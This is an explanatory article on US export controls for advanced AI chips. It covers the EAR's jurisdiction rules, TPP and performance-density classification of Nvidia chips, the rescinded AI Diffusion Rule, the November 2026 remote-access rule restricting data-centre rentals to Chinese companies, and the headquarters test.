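# US export controls on advanced chips and on Chinese companies' access to cloud computing

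## How US export controls reach chips and rented computing

The United States restricts the sale of its most capable computing chips to China. Since November 2026 it has also limited how much computing power on such chips data centres in other countries may rent to Chinese companies. Both restrictions are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the EAR under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to Congress's audit office, GAO (2026), the Act authorises the President to regulate exports, and certain high-risk activities of US persons, primarily through Commerce.

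The EAR are decades older than AI chips, and BIS fitted the chip controls into a structure meant for physical goods that cross borders. That is why the new restriction on cloud computing, for example, is written as a rule about shipping and transferring hardware.

### Why Washington controls computing power

A missile part has a recognisable military use, and a government can control it for that reason. An AI chip has no such mark on it, since the same processor can train a shopping assistant or a model that helps plan cyberattacks. BIS therefore controls the input. Its reasoning, in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is that a company with enough computing power can train and run models that support military and intelligence work. The examples given are weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage, theft of algorithms and disinformation.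 (The document uses "super intelligence", or SI, where earlier rules had "artificial intelligence", because an executive order changed the official term.)

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, takes a broader view of the aim, describing the controls since 2022 as part of an effort to keep Chinese companies from the computing power that frontier AI needs, for civilian as well as military purposes. The November 2026 rule gives this reading some support. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that ranks products or posts, because it said they do not pose the same threat. Otherwise the rule applies to any company headquartered in China, whether or not it has military ties.

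### The questions a transaction raises

*Part 732* of BIS's EAR, which explains how to use the regulations, assesses a transaction using five facts: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do. The last covers conduct such as financing or freight forwarding for a weapons project. Before considering these facts, the exporter must establish that the EAR apply. If the facts lead to a licence requirement, the exporter must find out whether a standing exception removes it and, if not, how BIS will judge an application.

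Under BIS's *Part 734*, the EAR cover everything located in the United States and everything of US origin anywhere in the world. They also cover certain foreign-made products of US technology, and foreign-made goods that contain more than a minimum share of controlled US content. That share is 25% of the value for most destinations and 10% for a few embargoed ones, though for some items any US content is enough. Coverage gives BIS jurisdiction over an item but does not by itself require a licence, so the exporter must then check whether one is needed.

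The next step is to classify the item. Each item on BIS's control list has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Most AI chips fall under 3A090, and the computers that contain them fall under 4A090. Items subject to the EAR but not on the list fall into a residual category, EAR99. Exporters may classify their own products or ask BIS to do it, and BIS must answer. An exporter who uses the wrong code still needs any licence that the correct code requires.

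For most items, the exporter then looks up the destination in the Country Chart, a grid of countries against reasons for control, where an X means the shipment needs a licence. A few codes, including those for AI chips, have their own lists of destinations instead. The list for the AI chip codes is in section 742.6 of the EAR.

The last factors are the user and the use, which can trigger a licence requirement even for goods that are not on any list. Three of the EAR's ten "general prohibitions" depend on what the item is and where it goes. The other seven concern conduct, such as dealing with a person whom BIS has barred from exporting, supplying a forbidden end use or end user, or proceeding with a deal knowing that it involves a violation. These seven apply in principle to everything under BIS's jurisdiction, including EAR99 goods.

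A licence exception is a standing permission to ship without an individual licence if certain conditions hold. It can lift a requirement based on the item and its destination, but generally not one based on conduct. The November 2026 restriction on rented computing is an end-use control, meaning it is triggered by what an item will be used for. When BIS writes a restriction this way, it also rules out most licence exceptions.

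### Export, reexport and in-country transfer

Exports, reexports and in-country transfers can all require a licence. CustomsMobile's *§ 734.13* defines exports to include sending an item out of the United States and giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which is a "deemed export" under the EAR. A reexport sends a controlled item from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer changes the item's user or its use within a foreign country.

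Because of the last two, the obligations still apply after a chip's first sale. If a company in Kuala Lumpur buys a rack of AI servers and later sells it to another company in the same city, that sale can require a US licence even if neither company has an office, an employee or a bank account in the United States.

### Why the EAR cover a chip made in Taiwan

US companies design most of the leading AI chips, but factories in Taiwan make them. A chip can go from there to a server assembler and on to a data centre without entering the United States. BIS controls such chips through the foreign direct product rule, which covers items made abroad with US technology, software or tools.

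The version for AI chips, section 734.9(h), has a product condition and a destination condition. A chip or computer meets the product condition if it carries one of the AI codes or a related one and is linked to US technology in one of two ways. The first is that it is the direct product of listed US technology or software. The second is that the plant that made it, or any "major component" of that plant, is the direct product of listed US technology.

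BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* defines a "major component" as any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. One essential machine is therefore enough, and it can come from outside the United States, because tools that foreign companies build with listed US technology also count. All leading chip factories depend on such tools and design software, so an advanced AI chip will almost always meet the product condition.

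The destination condition has broadened. The November 2024 text covered chips going to certain groups of countries, or to any company headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5, wherever the company's buying unit was located. D:5 lists the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. By August 2026, the text covered chips going to "any location worldwide". Section 734.9(h) therefore now covers a Taiwanese-made chip sold to a Malaysian company in Malaysia, which it did not in 2024.

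### What counts as knowledge

Many of these rules apply only if the seller has "knowledge" of some fact, for example that chips will go to a forbidden use. BIS defines the word more broadly than people use it in ordinary speech. Knowledge includes certainty, near certainty, and "an awareness of a high probability" that something is or will be the case. BIS can infer that awareness if a person consciously disregards known facts or wilfully avoids learning the facts.

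A reseller in Singapore might receive an order for two thousand AI chips from a three-month-old company with no data centre. If the reseller decides not to ask where the chips are going, and they turn up in Shenzhen, that decision can itself be evidence that it knew. A reseller that asked and checked the answers, but was deceived, is in a much better legal position.

Ignorance about the buyer helps a company less where the licence requirement depends on the item and its destination. A company that ships a 3A090 chip to Shanghai without authorisation has broken the rules, whatever it believed about the buyer. The direct product rule for AI chips also includes "knowledge" in its destination condition, but this has mattered little since the condition became worldwide, because any destination now meets it.

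### A licence requirement is not a ban

When a transaction needs a licence, BIS judges the application under a licence review policy. Under a presumption of denial, BIS starts from refusal and the applicant has to make the case for approval. Under case-by-case review, BIS and the other agencies involved weigh each application on its facts. If BIS refuses, it sends a letter with its reasons, and the applicant has 45 days to persuade BIS to change its decision.

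For AI chips made abroad, the licence requirement and the policy for reviewing applications are in different paragraphs of section 742.6, and BIS can change either one alone. In January 2026, it changed only the review policy. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for sales to China of chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. Exporters still needed a licence to sell an H200 to China, but they had a better chance of getting one.

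The November 2026 rule instead created a new requirement for chips in data centres that rent significant computing power to Chinese companies, with case-by-case review from the start. Headlines that describe chips as "banned" or "allowed" tend to omit this distinction, but much of the policy change of 2025 and 2026 is hard to follow without it.

### How a rule about shipments reaches a rental

When a provider rents out computing power, the chip stays where it is and only data and results cross the border. For years, BIS did not consider this an export, a reexport or a transfer. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this view to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which concluded that providing computing capacity over a grid or cloud fell outside the EAR. BIS reaffirmed that position in 2014. A Chinese company that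 could not buy a chip could therefore lawfully rent time on the same chip in a third country.

BIS kept that position in November 2026 but added a control on the hardware, and Wiley describes the result as a material narrowing of the carve-out. Anyone who ships AI chips knowing they will be used for such rentals above a set volume needs a licence. If a data centre starts such rentals only later, BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer, for which the operator needs a licence. This second requirement is harder to reconcile with the older framework, because the chips neither move nor change hands. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about the legal status of data centres that were already renting to Chinese companies "contestable".

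### From the first chip rule to the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS built the present controls in stages, starting on 7 October 2022 with controls on advanced chips, computers that contain them, some chipmaking equipment and certain activities of US persons. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the chip controls a year later. According to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS's purpose was to close loopholes and limit Beijing's ability both to buy and to make high-end chips.

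The December 2024 controls mainly targeted chipmaking. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the direct product rule and tightened controls on chipmaking tools and on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to AI chips. A companion rule added 140 organisations to the Entity List, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. Exports to parties on this US list need a licence, which BIS usually refuses. In January 2025, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* added extra checks for chip factories.

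These measures targeted China and a limited set of other countries, but the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in its last week, applied worldwide. The rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), required a licence to export AI chips to any destination and sorted countries into three tiers by how easily they could satisfy or be exempted from the requirement. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, 18 allies had the easiest access, through a broad licence exception, while countries under an arms embargo had the most restricted access. The many countries in the middle tier could obtain chips within limits, with an exception for small quantities. The rule also introduced the first controls on model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, for certain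 advanced models whose developers had not published the weights.

It also covered rented computing. According to Hogan Lovells, buyers using the exception for allies had to certify, for certain transactions, that they would not transfer the chips, or rent out access to them, outside the favoured countries. For large orders, BIS required the certificate before the first shipment. The threshold was 253 million units of total processing performance, the EAR's measure of chip speed, or roughly 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

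None of this took practical effect. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, Commerce announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). But the press release did not amend the rule, and its text remained in the regulations for another eighteen months. The law firm Pillsbury wrote that companies had to make "risk-based decisions" about compliance.

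The confusion extended to an older requirement, the headquarters test of November 2023, which treats a foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company as Chinese. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved this test to a new place in the EAR, so it was unclear whether BIS, in ignoring the rule, was also ignoring the test. Holland & Knight (2026) report that BIS received questions on this point and answered that the test still applied. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) dates that guidance to 31 May 2026, more than a year after the press release.

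BIS was slow to issue a replacement. It sent a rule to the White House budget office for review in February 2026 (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB*, 2026), but formally rescinded the old rule only with the remote-access rule of 19 November. The remote-access rule removed the worldwide licence requirement, several licence exceptions and the control on model weights. It restored the earlier, shorter list of destinations and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted to other users or countries without authorisation.

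Two parts of the AI Diffusion Rule survived: a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the direct product rule. The second is probably more important. If BIS had returned to the 2024 wording, it would have had much less control over chips shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia or Brazil, and therefore over the data centres that the new rule addresses.

| Date | Step | What changed |
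|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS controls advanced chips and computers containing them | Licence requirement |
| October 2023 | BIS widens the range of chips and countries and adds the headquarters test | Licence requirement |
| December 2024 | BIS extends the direct product rule and tightens controls on memory and chipmaking tools | Jurisdiction and licence requirement |
| January 2025 | BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule; a separate rule adds checks for chip factories | Jurisdiction, licence requirement and exceptions, worldwide |
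| May 2025 | Commerce announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Enforcement only; the text stays |
| January 2026 | BIS opens case-by-case review for some chip sales to China | Review policy only |
| May 2026 | BIS confirms that the headquarters test still applies | Nothing in the text; guidance only |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts chips used for large rentals to Chinese companies, adds five countries and rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule | Licence requirement; worldwide jurisdiction stays |

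## Classifying a chip

To find out whether a processor needs a licence, an exporter starts with its total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. TPP measures how fast the chip does arithmetic, and performance density relates that speed to the area of its silicon. BIS gives the formulas and thresholds in the text of ECCN 3A090 that it published in February 2025. Morrison Foerster's account of the November 2026 rule mentions no change to the thresholds.

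The entry covers more than the graphics processors (GPUs) that Nvidia sells for AI. BIS's examples include tensor and neural processors, reprogrammable chips and chips built for a single application.

### From a data sheet to TPP

AI models spend most of their computing time on one operation, which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. BIS builds its formula on this "multiply-accumulate" step:

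TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second. The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers multiplied. The formula includes the 2 because manufacturers conventionally count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Their published figures, in TOPS or TFLOPS, usually include this doubling already, so an exporter can usually multiply the data-sheet figure by the bit length. If the chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their scores.

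A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Most AI chips run half as fast when the numbers are twice as long, so their TPP is the same at both lengths. If a chip's TPP varies with the length, the highest value counts. Nvidia's H200 performs 67 TFLOPS on 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations use, for a TPP of 4,288, but its TPP at 8 bits is 15,832. An exporter who used the 64-bit figure would put the chip under the wrong paragraph of 3A090.

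Another easy mistake is to copy the highest speed from the chip's brochure. Recent Nvidia chips can skip half the multiplications if two of every four weights in a model are zero. Nvidia counts the skipped multiplications as done, which doubles the advertised speed. BIS requires the "dense" rate, which excludes this shortcut. The entry gives no reason for the choice, but a good one is that the dense rate is available for any model, whereas a developer can use the "sparse" rate only after pruning a model into the right pattern, which sometimes reduces its accuracy.

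The H200's data sheet lists 3,958 TFLOPS at 8 bits, with a footnote that the figure assumes sparsity. An exporter who missed the footnote would calculate a TPP of 31,664, twice the correct value. That would put the chip above the 21,000 limit for case-by-case review of sales to China, when it is well below.

### Performance density and the thresholds

Performance density is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimetres. A die is a single piece of silicon, and a large AI chip may contain several. BIS counts only logic dies, not memory, and only those made with non-planar transistors, the raised structures that leading factories have used since roughly the 16- and 14-nanometre generations. A designer therefore cannot lower a chip's performance density by adding a large, cheap die made with an older process.

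For chips designed or marketed for data centres, the two measures combine as follows.

| TPP | Outside 3A090.a and .b | 3A090.b | 3A090.a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | Any density | – | – |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | Density below 3.2 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | Density below 1.6 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
| 4,800 or more | – | – | Any density |

Small chips can fall into the strictest category. Nvidia's L4, a low-power data-centre card, has a TPP of only about 1,940, but its die is also small, at about 294 square millimetres. Its performance density is therefore 6.6, which puts it under 3A090.a along with chips many times faster.

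The middle row is hard to satisfy because chipmaking machines can print a single die of at most about 858 square millimetres. At that size, a chip with a TPP of 2,400 has a density of 2.8, far above the limit of 1.6. To get below the limit, the designer would have to spread the same performance over more than 1,500 square millimetres of advanced silicon, which takes two large dies and raises the cost. The practical ceiling for a data-centre chip on a single advanced die is therefore a TPP just under 2,400.

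A data-centre chip classified under 3A090.b can qualify for a licence exception that is closed to one under 3A090.a. Under BIS's April 2024 corrections, the Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) exception covers exports and reexports to China, and to companies headquartered there, if the exporter notifies BIS first. A companion exception, Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA), covers transfers within China, as well as certain other destinations, and needs no notification. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule* confirms that ACA, too, excludes data-centre items that meet the 3A090.a limits.

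Chip factories and packaging companies must presume that an advanced chip falls under 3A090.a unless they can show otherwise. High-bandwidth memory sold on its own falls under separate rules, in 3A090.c. Memory already packaged with a processor such as the H200 does not need that code, because the combined product's main function is processing.

### Four Nvidia chips

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market. Its reported speed is 296 TFLOPS at 8 bits, which gives a TPP of 296 × 8, or 2,368. It uses the same 814-square-millimetre die design as the H200, so its density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or 2.9. Its TPP is 32 below the 2,400 threshold, and its density is below the 3.2 threshold for its row.

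The H200 has a dense rate of 1,979 TFLOPS at 8 bits, so its TPP is 15,832. Dividing the TPP by the die area of 814 square millimeters gives a performance density of 19.4.

Nvidia publishes the B200's performance for a board of eight chips, which it rates at 72,000 TFLOPS at 8 bits with sparsity. That is 9,000 per chip, or 4,500 without sparsity, which gives a TPP of 36,000. The TPP is the same at 4 bits, because the chip runs twice as fast. Nvidia does not publish the area of the B200's two dies, but both are close to the maximum size, so the total is about 1,600 square millimetres.

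The Rubin GPU also has two dies of about the maximum size. Nvidia's January 2026 specifications list 35,000 TFLOPS at 4 bits for training, which gives a TPP of 140,000. Nvidia also advertises 50,000 TFLOPS for inference (running finished models), but that figure depends on a feature that compresses data as the chip works. Using the inference figure would raise the TPP to 200,000 without changing the chip's classification code.

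| Chip | Dense rate used | TPP | Density | Memory bandwidth | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 TFLOPS at 8 bits | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4.0 TB/s | Outside 3A090.a and .b |
| H200 | 1,979 TFLOPS at 8 bits | 15,832 | 19.4 | 4.8 TB/s | 3A090.a |
| B200 | 4,500 TFLOPS at 8 bits | 36,000 | About 22 | About 8 TB/s | 3A090.a |
| Rubin GPU | 35,000 TFLOPS at 4 bits | 140,000 | About 88 | About 22 TB/s | 3A090.a |

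The areas for the B200 and Rubin are estimates, but an error in them could not change the chips' classification, because density does not affect classification above a TPP of 4,800.

### Chips not made for data centres

To avoid controlling every fast graphics card, BIS excludes from 3A090.a and 3A090.b any chip that its maker neither designed nor marketed for data centres if the chip's TPP is below 4,800, whatever its performance density. Such a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under 3A090 but can qualify for the NAC and ACA licence exceptions.

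Nvidia's RTX 5090 and RTX 5090 D gaming cards fall on opposite sides of this line. Nvidia advertises the 5090 with 3,352 "AI TOPS", a sparse figure for 4-bit numbers. Halving it for the dense rate and multiplying by four gives a TPP of 6,704. The 5090 D, a version for China, has 2,375 AI TOPS and therefore a TPP of 4,750. The 5090 is controlled and could go to China only under a licence or an exception, while the 5090 D is outside the entry. If Nvidia had marketed the 5090 D for data centres, its density of more than 6 would have put it under 3A090.a.

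The test depends on the use for which the maker designed and marketed the card, so a gaming card keeps its classification even if a company puts it in a server rack. This makes the exclusion easy to apply, but it leaves the end-use controls to deal with a buyer who assembles many such cards for a forbidden purpose.

### Servers and other products that contain the chips

Most customers buy chips already mounted on circuit boards or installed in servers or whole racks. If the control covered only bare chips, an exporter could avoid it by soldering a chip to a board. ECCN 4A090 prevents this for computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain a chip meeting the 3A090.a or 3A090.b limits.

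Some products already fall under another entry on the control list. A server with encryption functions, for example, may belong under an encryption entry such as 5A002 or 5A992. In 2022 BIS covered these products with a catch-all for any other listed item that met the performance limits. It later replaced the catch-all with paragraphs lettered ".z" in nine entries (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). If an encryption server under 5A992 contains an H200, its code becomes 5A992.z. The other entries with a .z paragraph cover electronic components, several kinds of computer, and encryption and code-breaking products, including software.

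These codes depend on the performance of each chip in a product, not on their combined performance. A server with eight H20s has a combined TPP of 18,944, more than a single H200, but it does not fall under 4A090 because none of its chips meets the limits. Replacing one of the H20s with an H200 would bring the server under 4A090. The codes also do not apply to products because of chips that fall outside 3A090 for not being made for data centres, so they do not cover a desktop computer with an RTX 5090 D.

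The conditions an exception places on a chip also apply to products that contain the chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules* confirmed in 2024 that if a chip needs notification before export, a computer containing it does too. The remote-access rule uses the same codes, so classification also determines which hardware in a foreign data centre the rule covers.

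### Why BIS changed the test

When BIS first controlled AI chips in October 2022, it already used a threshold of 4,800 for speed multiplied by bit length, but the rule covered only chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. BIS included the second condition because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to each other. If the links are slow, the processors spend part of their time waiting.

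Because the controls covered only chips that met both conditions, Nvidia could avoid them by reducing link speed alone. The A800 was an A100 with its link speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, and the H800 was an H100 cut from 900 to 400. Both kept their full speed on the arithmetic that AI uses. The slower links were a handicap, but engineers could reduce it by arranging the work so that the chips communicated less, or communicated while calculating. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

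The 2023 rule dropped the link condition, so the A800 and H800, with TPPs of 4,992 and 15,832, became controlled on arithmetic speed alone. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added performance density to block another way around the rule, replacing one large chip with several small ones that are equally powerful together. Commenters had complained that only a small group of specialists could follow the 2022 rule. BIS disagreed, but it replaced the old entry's four technical sub-paragraphs with the present .a and .b, and said that one aim was to make the calculation easier.

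Nvidia then designed three chips that each fall just below a different one of the new thresholds. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368, against a threshold of 2,400. The L20 has a density of 3.14, against 3.2, and the L2 has a TPP of 1,544, against 1,600. Because the rules no longer limited the speed of links between chips, Nvidia also gave the H20 the full 900 gigabytes per second, which it had reduced on the H800.

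Nvidia sold these chips without a licence, as the published threshold allowed. It is more useful to criticise BIS for measuring too little of what makes a chip valuable than to call the chips loopholes.

In April 2025 the government restricted the H20 without changing the thresholds, by telling Nvidia in a letter that the chip needed a licence for China. Nvidia disclosed this to investors along with an expected charge of up to $5.5 billion. According to Nvidia, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link bandwidth or a combination of the two. For this requirement, the government had returned to measuring bandwidth, a kind of test it had dropped in 2023. Such a letter works quickly, but it binds only the company that receives it, and other sellers cannot look it up in the control list.

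### What TPP leaves out

Critics of the 2023 test had pointed to memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read from its own memory. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the model's weights for each token. A model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. An H20, at 4.0 terabytes per second, can read it about 57 times a second, compared with 48 times for an H100 and 69 for an H200. For a single user, these rates roughly cap the number of tokens per second. The H20 has 83% of the H200's memory bandwidth but 15% of its TPP.

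The comparison somewhat overstates the H20's performance, because providers rarely serve one user at a time. A chip can read a weight once and use it for everyone in a batch, so each additional user adds arithmetic but no extra reading of weights. On the figures above, arithmetic speed becomes the limit at about 37 simultaneous users for an H20 and about 206 for an H200. The real limits vary with the length of the conversations, because the chip must also read stored text for each user. Training and the initial processing of a long prompt also depend mainly on arithmetic. The criticism is therefore strongest for generating long answers and weakest for training large models, which was BIS's original concern. The distinction has become less clear as developers train models on large amounts of text that the models themselves generate.

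BIS has accepted part of the argument. Its January 2026 licensing rule sets a limit of 6,500 gigabytes per second on memory bandwidth alongside the limit of 21,000 TPP, and BIS also requires applicants to report the chip's link bandwidth and memory capacity. However, these figures only affect how BIS reviews an application. The thresholds in 3A090.a and 3A090.b still include no bandwidth limit, so a new chip with a TPP of 2,350 and twice the H20's memory bandwidth would fall outside both if its die were large enough. BIS would need another letter or a different rule to stop its export.

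### What happens as chips improve

The upper thresholds date from the time of Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020. The A100 has a TPP of 4,992 and a density of about 6.0, just above the rule's thresholds of 4,800 and 5.92. The H200 has about three times the A100's TPP, the B200 seven times and Rubin 28 times. While the thresholds stay fixed, the best chip that a Chinese company can buy without a licence falls further behind the best chip on the market. In 2023 an H20 had about a seventh of the TPP of an H100, then Nvidia's leading product, but it has only about a sixtieth of the TPP of Rubin.

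This is an advantage for a government that wants to preserve a lead, and it requires no new rule. But TPP does not track the gap exactly. It multiplies speed by bit length, so doubling a chip's speed by halving the bit length leaves its TPP unchanged. The B200 has 2.3 times the H200's TPP, but a developer whose model works well with 4-bit numbers gets about 4.5 times the H200's 8-bit speed.

A fixed threshold also covers more products each year. The RTX 5090, a gaming card, already exceeds a limit that BIS based on a data-centre chip. Chinese designs are improving too. Huawei's Ascend 910C, at roughly 780 TFLOPS for 16-bit numbers, has a TPP of about 12,500, more than five times that of the H20. As such chips become available in large numbers, American chips below the threshold become less attractive to Chinese buyers, and the case for keeping the threshold where it is depends more on how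 many chips Chinese factories can make.

Thresholds for whole data centres also become outdated as chips become more powerful. The remote-access rule's limit of 12,000,000 aggregate TPP equals about 758 H200s but only 86 Rubin chips.

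## Checking the buyer, its parent company and the destination

Once a product falls under 3A090 or 4A090, the exporter has to find out which country it is going to, which company will use it, and where that company's ultimate parent is headquartered. Any one of these facts can create a licence requirement. For example, a server bound for Japan can need a licence because of who ordered it. Selling to a respectable Malaysian company can also require one because of where the server is going.

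### Destinations that need a licence

BIS sorts countries into overlapping groups according to the concern they raise. The groups that matter for AI chips are D:1 (national security), D:4 (missile technology) and D:5 (arms embargoes). *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that D:5 includes more than 20 countries, among them China, Cuba, Iran and North Korea. Hong Kong counts as part of China, and the chip rules name Macau separately.

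BIS first applied all three groups to chips in October 2023. The change extended the controls to countries such as Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, which were not under an arms embargo. It left out members of the groups that are also close US partners. The eCFR's *Regional stability*, in its June 2026 text, excludes any destination that is also in A:5 or A:6, the two groups for such partners. Israel, for example, is in both D:4 and A:6.

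In that text, the three groups applied only to 3A090.b chips and products containing them. For the more powerful 3A090.a chips, the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement remained in the regulations. Since November 2026, as Morrison Foerster explain, exporters have needed a licence to send 3A090.a chips to the three groups plus Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. An exporter can therefore send a B200 to a Japanese or German company without a licence, as long as nothing about the buyer or the use requires one.

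BIS added the five countries to the paragraph that had covered only the .a chips since January 2025. An exporter shipping a 3A090.b chip to Singapore should check the codes in that paragraph before assuming that the new requirement applies.

### Why BIS added five countries

BIS says the five countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) mentions the best-known suspected case, which involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company.

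BIS already required a licence for sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in these countries. But that requirement works only if the seller finds out who the buyer's parent is, and a determined Chinese company can order chips through a firm with local shareholders and a local director. If the requirement is based on destination, the seller must apply for a licence whoever the local buyer is, and BIS can examine the deal before the chips leave.

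The burden falls largely on honest buyers, who now have to wait for a licence that their competitors in Japan do not need. Smugglers can also move to a country that is not on the list. BIS anticipated this and allowed the Secretary of Commerce to add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. It also warned that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the US export control system.

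On the day BIS released the rule, a Singaporean government spokesperson said that Singapore does not condone companies using their association with it to get around other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, 2026). Two days later, Singapore and the US agreed to follow up on arrangements for "continued trusted access" to American technology (CNA, *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*, 2026). Such arrangements could eventually make licences easier to get, but the agreement did not take Singapore off the list.

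Chips already on their way when the rule took effect on 19 November may be exempt from the new requirement. Morrison Foerster describes a 30-day savings clause that covers such shipments only under certain conditions.

### The exclusion for US-headquartered companies

Exporters do not need a licence under the five-country requirement if the chips are for a company that is headquartered in the United States or whose ultimate parent is. According to Morrison Foerster, the company must be the ultimate consignee (the party abroad that finally receives the goods) or the end user. A Malaysian subsidiary of an American cloud company therefore qualifies.

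The exclusion depends on reporting. Stan writes that the US companies must file monthly reports, whereas Morrison Foerster says the exporter, reexporter or transferor must file them. In many cases these will be the same company, because large cloud companies often ship servers to their own foreign subsidiaries. If a distributor ships the servers instead, Morrison Foerster's reading is safer, and the contract should state who files.

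This exclusion gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones in all five added countries. An American company and a Malaysian one could order identical servers for neighbouring buildings, and only the Malaysian order would need a licence. BIS has a reason to treat them differently, since it can investigate and fine a parent company in the United States much more easily than a foreign one. However, the exclusion applies only in those five countries, so it does not cover a data centre in a D:4 country. It also does not remove the separate restriction on renting computing power to Chinese companies.

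The table shows how destination and headquarters together affect the licence requirement for a data-centre chip under 3A090.a, such as the B200, in early December 2026. It covers cases where no licence exception applies and nothing else about the buyer or the use requires a licence.

| Headquarters of the buyer or its ultimate parent | Chips going to China | Chips going to Malaysia or Singapore | Chips going to Japan |
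|---|---|---|---|
| China | Licence | Licence | Licence |
| United States | Licence | No licence, with reports | No licence |
| Malaysia | Licence | Licence | No licence |
| Japan | Licence | Licence | No licence |

### The headquarters test

The top row of the table comes from the headquarters test, which took effect on 17 November 2023. The test requires a licence to send advanced chips anywhere outside the United States if the company they are for, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg list it among the 2023 rule's measures against circumvention. Before the test took effect, a Chinese company could avoid the destination controls by having a subsidiary elsewhere place the order.

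BIS based the test on where a company is headquartered rather than where it is incorporated. An incorporation test would have missed Alibaba and Tencent, which are incorporated in the Cayman Islands but run their businesses from Hangzhou and Shenzhen. The chips also need only be "for" such a company, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement by invoicing a local middleman that is buying on the company's behalf.

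The test is harder to apply to a company that moves. If a Chinese start-up transfers its management to Singapore and has no parent in China, it may no longer meet the test, even if most of its engineers are still in Beijing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) does not define "headquartered" or "ultimate parent company" and sets no ownership threshold. A seller who is unsure can ask BIS for an advisory opinion or apply for a licence.

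### Did the test lapse after May 2025?

BIS issued that guidance on 31 May 2026 to answer whether the headquarters test still applied after Commerce decided not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The question had troubled exporters for a year.

In 2023 BIS placed the requirement in section 744.23 of the EAR, for both .a and .b chips. The AI Diffusion Rule then moved the part for .a chips to section 742.6 and made it part of the new worldwide licence requirement (Crowell & Moring, 2026). The resulting paragraph does not mention headquarters, because a requirement for every destination already covers Chinese subsidiaries.

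The confusion was about the stronger chips. BIS had not moved the requirement for .b chips, so an exporter could be sure that a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia needed a licence for a modest data-centre chip, but not that it needed one for a B200.

BIS reasoned in the guidance that it had suspended only the AI Diffusion Rule's "new compliance requirements" and that the headquarters test was older than the rule, so exporters should keep applying for licences unless an exception was available. BIS also referred readers to its procedure for voluntarily disclosing violations, which suggests that it thought some companies might have sold chips without a required licence. But it told genuine data-centre operators that, "until further notice", they did not have to stop using or servicing their chips because of the guidance.

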